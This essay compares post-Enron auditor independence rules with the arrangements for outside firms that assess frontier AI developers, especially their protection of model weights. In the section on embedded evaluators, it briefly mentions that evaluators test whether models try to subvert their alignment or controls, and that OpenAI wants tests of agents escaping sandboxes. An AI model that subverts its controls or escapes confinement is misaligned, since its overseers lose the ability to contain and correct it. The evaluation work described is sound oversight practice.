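# Auditor independence rules and the cybersecurity assessors of AI developers

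## What security assessors do for AI developers, and what the law asks of them

Auditor independence rules limit what else an accounting firm may sell to a company whose accounts it audits. The United States tightened those rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, because lawmakers feared that an auditor earning large consulting fees from a client would be too lenient when auditing that client. The same concern now applies to the outside firms that have begun to judge how safely companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. A security assessor is an outside firm or body that judges a developer's defences and reports a conclusion that others rely on. People disagree about whether a developer should also be allowed to pay its assessor to design or repair those defences. Some would forbid it, others would allow it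 under safeguards such as disclosure and separate teams, and still others think the main problem is that the developer chooses and pays its assessor at all.

### What there is to steal

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Most of the cost of a model is in training, which sets those numbers by running a huge stock of specialised chips for months. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and search it for weaknesses at leisure, and the developer cannot recall it. Weights are therefore an obvious target for a government that is behind in AI or wants to know what a rival's models can do.

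How hard model weights are to steal depends on who is trying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, sorts defences into five security levels according to the attacker that each would probably stop. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 can keep out a professional hacker who is spending little on the target. Level 3 should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 is for the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and level 5 is for the few operations that the most capable of those groups give top priority. This section is concerned with levels 4 and 5, where the attacker is state-level, meaning an intruder with the money, staff, patience and secret techniques of a leading national intelligence service. An assessor who calls a developer "secure" tells readers very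 little without also saying which attackers it could stop.

Weight theft is also easier to hide than accounting fraud, which makes the assessor matter more. A company with false accounts tends to run out of cash eventually, and the fraud becomes public. A skilled spy copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never discover the theft. In that case, nothing reveals that the assessor approved inadequate defences.

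### One firm, three jobs

Suppose a developer hires a security firm to design the storage for its weights. The firm proposes that the weights stay encrypted everywhere except on the chips that run the model, and that two people approve any export. This is advisory work, meaning paid advice on how to design or choose defences. A year later, a test reveals that an old backup account can still read an unencrypted copy of the weights. The developer pays the firm to rebuild the backup system, which is remediation. Then an insurer or a government customer wants proof that the weights are safe, and the developer asks the same firm, which knows the system better than anyone, to examine the defences and sign a certificate. This is assessment, which means testing or reviewing defences to reach a conclusion for people other than the client's managers.

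The certificate can now be unreliable for two reasons. The first is that the firm is assessing its own work, which accountants call the self-review threat. If the two-person rule is easy to get round, the firm's staff are less likely to notice, because they chose the design thinking it was sound. If they do notice, reporting the flaw means admitting that they designed the rule badly. The second reason is fee dependence. If the certificate earns the firm $1 million and next year's design and repair contracts would earn it $10 million, an unwelcome finding puts the larger sum at risk.

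A remedy for one of these problems may do little for the other. A charity that designed the storage for free would still struggle to judge its own design impartially. A firm that had never worked on the storage but hoped to win the contract to replace it would have no work of its own to defend and a strong reason to please the developer. A firm that sells only assessments still wants the developer to hire it again next year, so a ban on advisory work and remediation can reduce fee dependence but not eliminate it.

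### Who does the assessing now

Accounting firms do the most routine assessments. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security (and, if the company wishes, other areas such as confidentiality and availability), measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The stronger version, Type 2, covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, not just whether they looked right on one day. Business customers commonly ask for such a report before they hand over their data. But the company describes its own system and picks its own controls, and the criteria don't require defences that could stop a foreign intelligence service, so a developer could have a clean SOC 2 report with defences that RAND would place at level 2.

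Penetration testers go further and attack the developer's systems. The developer agrees to the attack and sets its scope and how many weeks it lasts, and the testers usually report to the developer's own managers. Under the definition above, much of their work therefore doesn't count as assessment until the developer shows the results to somebody else. Security companies that sell these tests commonly sell design and repair as well, and few people find this strange in ordinary corporate security.

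Some assessors specialize in AI. Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how well frontier models can hack, and its co-founder Dan Lahav co-wrote the RAND report. In 2025 the firm also published a study with Anthropic on confidential inference, which means running a model inside sealed hardware that keeps the weights and users' data private. The firm has therefore worked on both design and testing for the same developer, though a joint study doesn't prove that there was a paid advisory contract. This overlap is probably hard to avoid in such a small field.

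The newest assessors work inside the developers' own offices, and the terms of their work are much better documented than those of other assessors. Anthropic began with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will attack new models to find their faults, assess their alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended) and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now had "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

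OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo, for example, is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

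Neither company lists protecting weights from theft among the subjects for these evaluators. The closest subject appears in a document OpenAI published in September on what it wants outside assessors to do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants authorised tests of how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted part of a computer. Such tests overlap somewhat with protecting weights, since a flaw that lets an agent out may also let an intruder in. But the adversary in these tests is the developer's own model, so testers don't have to consider threats such as an intelligence service bribing an engineer or tampering with a shipment of servers.

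None of these arrangements is an assessment of the security of model weights, but they are the best public evidence of the terms on which a frontier developer will give an outsider access.

Embedded assessors have less access than the word "embedded" suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation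 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access, for six weeks on site, is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The developers have pushed hardest over what evaluators may publish. Both companies sought significant control over it, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows the effect. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found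 most informative. METR kept the right to say so and to list what was missing. At OpenAI, Transluce may publish nothing about models that the company uses only internally, although the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo's staff may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

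An assessor of weight security should expect less freedom than this. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers. A description of the weaknesses in a developer's weight storage would help people trying to steal the weights, so the case for keeping it secret is far stronger. Readers of such an assessment would get little more than a conclusion, and they would have to decide whether to believe the people who signed it.

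### What else these evaluators sell, and to whom

Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need, and its standard is strict. Evaluators may not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not easily meet this standard. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture also earns its money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in the reputation of the tools it deploys. None of this is advisory work on Anthropic's defences, so a rule like the one against accountants consulting for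 their audit clients would not obviously cover it. To its credit, Anthropic openly acknowledged the funding problem, saying that pooled or government money would be better but that neither yet existed.

Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internal workings of models, and under OpenAI's plan its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some too. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and on the definitions above he is right, because a conclusion meant mostly to help the client's staff fix things is advice. That advice may be very useful, and it becomes a problem only if somebody later counts it as an outside check. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire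 declined, which suggests how close an assessor and a developer can become without either breaking any rule.

The nonprofits also have ties to developers, though looser ones. METR says it is funded by donations and takes no fees, though developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for evaluations and other research. Transluce is taking no payment for the OpenAI pilot beyond the cost of computing, equipment and desk space. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* lists Transluce's revenue sources for 2025: 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts, and nothing came from the companies themselves. The policy allows Transluce to sell evaluations or products to developers if it discloses the sales, but as of November 2026 Transluce had carried out no paid evaluation. The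 policy also bars staff who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. Apollo markets a monitoring product, Watcher, alongside its research.

A gift from a developer's employees is somewhat better than a fee from the developer, because no manager at Anthropic can cancel the donations over a bad report. But more than a third of a budget is a lot to draw from people whose wealth may depend on the companies being evaluated, and a rule that covered only consulting fees would miss these donations.

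### The Illinois audit

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois is the first American state to require an outside check, under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The Act binds "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Much of it takes effect at the start of 2027, but only from January 1, 2028 must each such developer publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a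 first violation and $3 million for later ones.

One of the ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover is its cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, and must also give a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. But the Act doesn't require any particular level of security, whether on RAND's scale or another. A developer that honestly described defences at RAND's level 2, and kept to them, could pass even if a state-level attacker had already broken in.

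The state might not learn of the theft itself, either. A developer must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death, bodily injury or another of the listed harms. If an intelligence service quietly copied the weights, the theft would cause none of these harms for some time, if ever.

The Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party", and from making the payment, or its amount, depend on the results of the audit. The audit report must describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts the personnel involved have. The audit provisions do not expressly ban consulting. They also set no look-back period (the time before an assessment during which the firm must not have sold the client certain services) and no cooling-off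 period (the time a person must wait before moving between an assessor and a developer it assesses).

A consulting contract is probably not a "financial interest" on the ordinary reading of the phrase, which the legislature did not define. Having a financial interest *in* a company usually means owning part of it or having lent it money. The Act also lets the developer compensate the auditor "for its services", so earning fees from the developer can't by itself be the forbidden interest, or no auditor could qualify. And requiring a report on conflicts of interest would be odd if every firm with a conflict were already disqualified.

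The Act can also be read more broadly. "Services" may mean only the audit, in which case the permission does not cover consulting fees, and a firm with a long contract to run a developer's defences plainly gains if the developer prospers. A firm paid in shares would clearly have a stake in the developer. The Act also calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and an enforcer might argue that this includes the accountants' rules on independence. But accountants wrote their standards mainly for financial statements, and nobody has settled what the accepted standards are for auditing an AI safety framework. Unless a court or the Attorney General adopts the broad reading, a developer's lawyers will work from the narrow one.

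On that reading, a firm that designed and later repaired the weight storage may also audit it, provided that neither side owns a stake in the other and the fee does not depend on the result. The firm could even finish the repairs the week before the audit began. Disclosure might not reveal much, because the Act requires the firm to disclose the conflicts of the *personnel* involved. A firm could truthfully say that nobody on the audit team had a conflict while another department collected ten times the audit fee. A stricter firm would disclose the contract anyway, under the heading of its procedures. The developer must put the report on its website within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A developer may try to use one of these grounds to hide a consulting contract, but it is difficult to see how any of them would justify it.

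The Illinois auditor will have better access than the evaluators now at OpenAI. The developer must grant access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes. It may require the auditor to read the material on site without taking notes, which seems sensible for protecting model weights. The auditor's report must also include any recommendations for improvement, so auditors will give some advice even if they don't sell it.

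### Other laws and promises

Unlike Illinois, California and New York do not require AI developers to hire an auditor. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini describe the Illinois Act as largely modelled on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with the audit requirement as the new element. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require it to hire any. Neither state has therefore had to decide what other services an auditor may sell.

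The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses weight theft more directly. Developers may sign it as one way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker their defences should stop, a detail Illinois leaves out. The Code also includes outside security reviews among the ways of checking those defences. Naming the attackers gives an assessor something definite to test against and makes an overly lenient verdict easier to spot.

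At the federal level, developers have so far made only a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which Anthropic says companies made when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but Illinois passed its Act anyway. If Congress overrode such laws before 2028, the first mandatory audit of a frontier developer in the United States might never happen.

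## The auditor independence rules that followed Enron

In 2002, Congress listed services that American accountants may not sell to the companies they audit, in response to the collapse of Enron and the conduct of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Illinois passed no such list for the auditors of AI developers.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

On December 2, 2001, Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. The company had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer ran. In November it had cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million. Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts every year.

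In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Since the mid-1990s Andersen had also done much of Enron's internal audit, the checks that a company runs on its own records and controls. An outside auditor usually relies on those checks to some extent, so Andersen was partly relying on its own work. If it had missed a problem in the internal audit, it had a reason not to find that problem in the outside audit.

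The harm done by the consulting is harder to judge. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that a good part of the $27 million was for tax and for work closely tied to the audit, most of which the law still allows. The audit fee alone also gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and one of them wrote afterwards that the fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, and the next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen removed him from Enron matters. A firm that sold only audits might have done the same to keep $25 million a year. Enron is therefore strong evidence that a very large client can distort its auditor's judgement, but weaker evidence that a ban on consulting would have prevented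 this.

In October 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began asking about the partnerships. One of Andersen's lawyers reminded the staff of the firm's policy on keeping and destroying records, and the Houston office started shredding Enron documents and deleting emails. It stopped more than two weeks later, after the SEC sent a subpoena.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002. Clients had been leaving since the indictment in March, and by the end of August the firm had given up auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong. By then little of the firm remained, and the five big accounting firms had become four. The case was about the shredding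 of documents, so the jury did not have to decide whether consulting fees had corrupted the audits.

### The weaker rule of 2000

Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had tried to ban much of this work before Enron collapsed. In June 2000 he proposed to stop auditors from designing their clients' financial computer systems and from taking over their internal audit. Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG opposed the plan, arguing that nobody had shown that consulting had compromised a single audit, and that auditors who know a client's systems well do a better job. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, also wrote to the SEC to oppose it. Levitt later recalled that members of Congress had threatened the SEC's funding if it adopted the plan, and he accepted a weaker version.

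The compromise was the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in November 2000. An auditor could still design a client's financial systems as long as the client's managers took responsibility for them. It could also do up to 40% of the client's internal audit work on accounting controls, or all of it if the client had less than $200 million in assets. The SEC delayed the limits on internal audit and valuation work until August 2002, after Enron had gone bankrupt and Congress had passed a stricter law.

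The other half of the compromise required listed companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for the audit and for everything else. Enron disclosed the $27 million in the spring of 2001, so its shareholders could see that the auditor was earning more from other work than from the audit. Few seem to have cared until the company began to fail. One case isn't enough to show whether disclosure works, but this one is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone is enough.

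Some of the big accounting firms were already getting out of consulting. Andersen's sister business, Andersen Consulting, broke away in 2000 and renamed itself Accenture. Anthropic has now hired Accenture to evaluate its models.

### What Congress barred

Enron alone might not have been enough to change the law. In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting. The next month Congress almost unanimously passed *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies, and its second title covers auditor independence.

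Section 201 makes it unlawful for a firm to sell a company whose accounts it is auditing "any non-audit service, including" nine listed kinds. The next paragraph of the Act allows services outside the list, which the quoted words alone would ban, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The SEC then defined each listed kind of service in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* and, more briefly, in *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003). Some commenters on its draft wanted a ban on most or all non-audit services, but the SEC kept to the list.

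| Barred service | What the auditor may not do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Prepare the accounts that it will then audit | Keep records that the audit will not touch |
| Financial information systems | Design the software that produces the accounts | Work on systems unrelated to the accounts |
| Appraisals and valuations | Value the unfinished research of a company that the client has bought | Value assets for tax purposes only |
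| Actuarial services | Calculate an insurer's reserves for future claims | Explain the methods and assumptions |
| Internal audit | Take over the client's own checks on its accounting controls | Check operations unrelated to the accounts |
| Management and human resources | Stand in as finance director, or search for a new one | Interview candidates for finance jobs if the client asks |
| Broking, investment advice and investment banking | Sell the client's shares to investors | Nothing comparable |
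| Legal and expert services | Help the client's lawyers fight an SEC investigation | Testify to the facts of its own audit work |
| Anything else that the PCAOB bars by regulation | Sell a tax-avoidance scheme of its own that is unlikely to hold up | Give ordinary tax advice |

The SEC's reasons for barring auditors from keeping their clients' books would apply equally well to security work. Self-review and fee dependence can both discourage an accountant from mentioning an error in books kept by their own firm, since the firm could be sued or lose the bookkeeping contract.

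The bans on systems, internal audit and management functions are the most relevant to protecting model weights, and the SEC was fairly clear about what they allow and forbid. An auditor may study a client's controls, test them and recommend improvements, because all of that is part of an audit. It may not design the controls or put them in place, because that means making management's decisions. If another company is building the client an inventory system, the auditor may even suggest better controls for it. Under the same rules, the security firm in the earlier example could report the old backup account and recommend closing it, but could not rebuild the backup system and then certify the result.

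### Approval, rotation and the one-year wait

Section 202 requires the company's audit committee to approve in advance the audit and any other service from the auditor that the list doesn't bar. An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee the company's accounts, and under the Act they may not be affiliated with the company or take consulting fees from it. Non-audit services worth no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year are exempt from advance approval if nobody recognised them as non-audit services at the outset and the committee approves them before the audit ends. The company must tell investors what the committee approved, and the SEC requires it to publish the fees it pays the auditor under four headings: audit, audit-related, tax and other.

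Tax work is the main non-audit service that auditors may still sell to their audit clients. Firms had long prepared these clients' tax returns and advised on them, and Congress named tax services in the Act as work that an audit committee could approve. The SEC added a few limits. For example, an auditor may not represent its client in tax court, and audit committees should scrutinize any scheme that the auditor proposed and whose only purpose may be to avoid tax. Many people wanted tax services barred, and the argument for allowing them rested partly on custom.

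Individual auditors can also become too close to a client, even if their firm sells it nothing but the audit. Section 203 therefore requires the partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it to step down after five years. The SEC added that they must stay off the audit for another five. It also required other senior partners on the audit to rotate off after seven years and stay off for two. Very small firms are exempt from rotation if the PCAOB reviews their work at least every three years. The accounting firm itself can stay as long as the client wants, although Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years.

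Under section 204, the auditor must tell the audit committee about the client's most important accounting policies, any alternative treatments it has discussed with managers, and which treatment it prefers. Before this, a disagreement between the auditor and the finance director could easily have stayed between them. A security assessor could be given a similar duty to report disagreements to the board, since the security chief may have chosen the defences being assessed.

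Section 206 deals with people who move from the auditor to the client. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer or other top financial officer worked on that company's audit during the previous year. The accounting firm is penalized by losing the client. The SEC widened the rule to cover anyone who influences the accounts, including directors, but exempted most people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit.

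The wait can be much longer than a year, because the SEC counts from one annual report to the next. In one of its examples, an auditor last works on a client's audit on March 24, 2003, just after the client has filed its report. If the client hired that person for a senior finance job before March 11, 2005, the audit firm would lose its independence.

This rule may not have helped at Enron. Richard Causey, its chief accounting officer, had joined from Andersen years before he took that post. A cooling-off period can stop auditors from going easy on a client that has just offered them a job, but it does little about friendships that outlast the period.

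### The four principles behind Rule 2-01

No list can cover every way an auditor might get too close to a client, so the SEC also has a general standard in Rule 2-01, printed in the federal code as *§ 210.2–01* (2021). An accountant fails the standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge objectively and impartially. Auditors must therefore appear independent as well as be independent, and even an honest auditor can fail.

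Four principles guide the SEC in applying the standard. A service or relationship is suspect if it

- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest,
- has the auditor checking its own work,
- makes the auditor act as one of the client's managers or employees, or
- turns the auditor into an advocate for the client.

The SEC's 2003 release named only three principles and left out the one on interests, though the rule covers interests in detail elsewhere. An auditor may not own any shares in the client or accept a fee that depends on a result, and its audit partners may not earn bonuses for selling the client other services.

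That ban on bonuses addresses fee dependence at the level of the partner who signs the report. A firm may stand to gain a great deal from a client's future business, but the partner may be less tempted by that business if none of the gain comes back as pay. None of the published arrangements for AI evaluators includes a comparable rule on how individual evaluators earn their bonuses.

Rule 2-01 has an exception for five of the barred services (bookkeeping, systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal audit). The firm may do the work if it is "reasonable to conclude" that the results will not be subject to audit procedures, meaning the auditors will not have to test them. An auditor might build software for booking meeting rooms, but not the software that adds up sales. The SEC assumes that the auditors will test the results unless the firm has good reason to think otherwise. For some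 services, the first draft barred only work that the auditor was "reasonably likely" to test. The SEC changed the wording so that firms could use the exception less often.

A similar exception for security assessors would depend on whether a firm's earlier work falls within what it now has to assess, which would happen far more often than in accounting. An auditor can safely ignore software for booking meeting rooms because it has no effect on a company's profits, but an intruder can start there if someone reused the booking password on a more useful system. An assessor who has to say whether a state-level attacker could reach the weights can safely exclude very little of the company. An exception copied word for word from Rule 2-01 would probably either almost never apply or be badly abused.

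Another difficulty is the ban's short look-back period. The ban covers services provided during what the SEC calls the audit and professional engagement period, which begins at the start of the period that the accounts cover, even if the client hires the auditor later. A firm hired in June to audit the accounts for that calendar year must have sold the client no barred services since January. If the firm finished installing a system the previous December, it would fall outside the specific ban, and the SEC would have to use the general standard against it. This gap would matter more in security, because a developer may keep using the same system for storing model weights for as long as it works, whereas accounts start afresh every year.

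### The PCAOB's rules

The PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards* contains the rules the board added to the SEC's. Rule 3520 requires firms to be independent throughout the engagement and to obey the SEC's rules. Rule 3521 repeats the ban on fees that depend on results. Rule 3522 bars auditors from selling secret or aggressive tax schemes to clients, and Rule 3523 generally bars them from doing the personal taxes of the executives who oversee a client's accounts. Rule 3524 sets out what the firm must tell the audit committee before selling the company any other tax service.

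Rule 3525 is the closest match to security work because it covers services related to a client's internal controls over financial reporting. These controls are much like security defences. A company might require two people to approve any large payment, just as a developer might require two people to approve any export of its model weights. Before the audit committee approves such a service, the accounting firm must describe it in writing, discuss with the committee how it might affect the firm's independence, and keep a record of the discussion. According to Hamilton's *Audit Committee Must Pre-Approve Non-Audit Internal Control Services* (2007), the aim is to give committees enough information to decide.

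Under a note to Rule 3525, an auditor is not independent if it has designed or implemented the client's internal controls, or if managers have handed it responsibility for them. The audit committee cannot waive this limit, so its approval matters only for other work on the controls, such as a separate review of one part of them. Lawmakers writing a similar rule for security assessors could reasonably start with this note and replace "internal control over financial reporting" with "protection of model weights".

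The SEC has enforced this rule against one of the biggest firms. In 2019 PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed to pay more than $7.9 million after the SEC found that it had helped design and install software related to an audit client's financial reporting, and had made decisions that belonged to the client's managers. The SEC also found that on 19 engagements, for 15 clients, the firm had failed to give audit committees what Rule 3525 requires, in some cases describing non-audit work as audit work. PricewaterhouseCoopers settled without admitting or denying the findings. The rule was already more than a decade old, and the firm had far more lawyers and compliance staff than any AI evaluator does, so a ban on security assessors would need somebody to check the contracts.

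Finally, Rule 3526 requires the firm to tell the audit committee about every relationship that might affect its independence, before it accepts the audit and every year after that. According to Treasury & Risk's *When Is an Auditor Independent?* (2008), an older standard required this information only after an audit, when it was too late for the committee to choose another firm. The Illinois Act has much the same weakness, because the auditor discloses conflicts in its report, after the audit is finished.

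### What the rules left alone

Companies still pay their own auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, which also sets the fee, but the committee's members are the company's own directors. The same Act funded the PCAOB through a levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value, so that no company can punish its regulator by taking its business elsewhere. Congress could have paid for audits through a similar levy but chose not to.

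The ban also applies only to a firm's own audit clients. The SEC says its rules do not limit what a firm may sell to companies it doesn't audit. A firm can audit one carmaker and redesign the accounting systems of its rival, and many do. Several of the big firms that sold their consulting businesses around 2000 later built new ones. Such a firm may hope to win an audit client's consulting work after giving up the audit, which leaves it somewhat dependent on that client for fees. Sector-wide separation of auditing and consulting would remove this dependence, but the United States has never imposed it on accountants.

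Congress also considered making companies change accounting firms periodically, but in section 207 it only ordered a study. The Government Accountability Office did the study and reported in 2003 that forced rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, because a new auditor would have to learn the company from scratch. Similarly, a security assessor in its first year at a frontier developer would probably miss things it would catch in its third.

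All of these rules protect financial accounts. They do not stop the accounting firm that audits a listed AI developer from designing the developer's storage for model weights, since the storage is presumably unrelated to the accounts and the audit committee can approve the work. The firm could not run the storage afterwards, because ongoing monitoring counts as a management function. Whether the firm could certify its own design would depend on the rules governing the certificate. In Illinois, it could, on the narrow reading of the Act.

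### The European and British versions

The European Union went further than the United States in some ways. A 2014 regulation, in force since 2016, lists services that auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers may not provide to their clients. It also caps an auditor's fees for other non-audit services at 70% of the average audit fee that the client paid over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee had averaged $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million, well under the $27 million that Andersen received for non-audit work.

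A fee cap helps with fee dependence but hardly at all with self-review. An auditor who designs a control for $100,000 is under the cap and still has to judge its own design. The EU regulation deals with self-review separately, by barring auditors from designing internal controls or financial computer systems during the period under audit and the year before it. No other service on the EU's list of prohibited services has this extra year. The lawmakers seem to have reasoned, sensibly, that a control stays in use after the design work ends. The EU also requires companies to change accounting firms, normally after ten years, though member states may allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender.

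Britain has tried to separate the auditors from the consultants inside each of the four biggest accounting firms. In January 2018 Carillion, a large construction company, collapsed less than a year after KPMG had approved its accounts. Some politicians wanted to break up the four firms. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, instead asked them in 2020 to run their audit practices separately by June 2024, a policy called operational separation. Each audit practice has a board with a majority of independent members and publishes its own profits. The rest of the firm may not keep subsidising the audit practice, and audit partners' pay should depend on the practice's profits and the quality of their audits.

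Operational separation goes further than the American ban on bonuses, since an audit partner should gain nothing from the consultants' success. But the firm is still one partnership with one name, and its leaders still care about both sides of the business. The separation also depended on the firms' cooperation, because the regulator had no legal power to impose it. Separate teams are among the safeguards most often proposed for security assessors, and the British scheme shows that separation can go well beyond where people sit to include how partners are paid.

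### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The SEC had already trimmed its independence rules once, in *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), which was meant to focus them on the relationships and services most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. Auditors of companies selling shares to the public for the first time now have to meet the SEC's standard only from the start of the last financial year before the company files to list, as long as they met whatever rules applied before that. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), published by the Texas society of accountants (TXCPA), notes that the general standard stayed the same, but criticizes the SEC for never considering whether there was extensive evidence of firms failing to comply with the existing rules.

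In January 2026 the SEC, under its chairman Paul Atkins, named Demetrios Logothetis chairman of the PCAOB and appointed three other board members. Accounting Today's *SEC Plans Changes on Audit and Accounting Requirements* (2026) expected them to be friendlier to the industry. Their largest change so far is to QC 1000, the standard that governs how accounting firms control the quality of their own work, including their independence.

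The version of QC 1000 that the SEC approved in 2024 required every firm to evaluate its own quality controls each year and have named people certify the result. The biggest firms also had to appoint an outsider to check the judgements behind that evaluation. Only 14 of more than 1,600 registered firms audited enough companies in 2023 to need one (CPA Practice Advisor, *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*). In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop the outsider requirement (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and in September it voted to relax the standard (Cohn, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*, 2026). The SEC approved the amendments in early November, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

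These changes don't alter the list of barred services, but they may raise or lower how often firms are caught selling them. The PCAOB plans to rebuild its inspections around firms' quality controls, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, thinks this may be tougher on firms, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

The SEC's plan to ease the "post-Enron rules" concerns audits of internal financial controls, not auditor independence. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, many listed companies have had to pay their auditor for an opinion on these controls as well as on their accounts. The SEC has proposed to exempt about 1,700 more companies, or 27% of the total, as Umesh reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026). The exemption would cover companies whose publicly traded shares are worth less than $2 billion. It would also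 cover newly listed companies for their first five years, even technology companies worth more than $1 trillion. American accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees, which they are trying to protect.

The proposal would not change the independence rules, but it matters here because an opinion on controls is the part of a financial audit that most resembles a security assessment. Under the proposal, a frontier developer that listed its shares could go five years without an outside opinion on its financial controls, while Illinois would still require a yearly audit of its safety framework, including the protection of its model weights.

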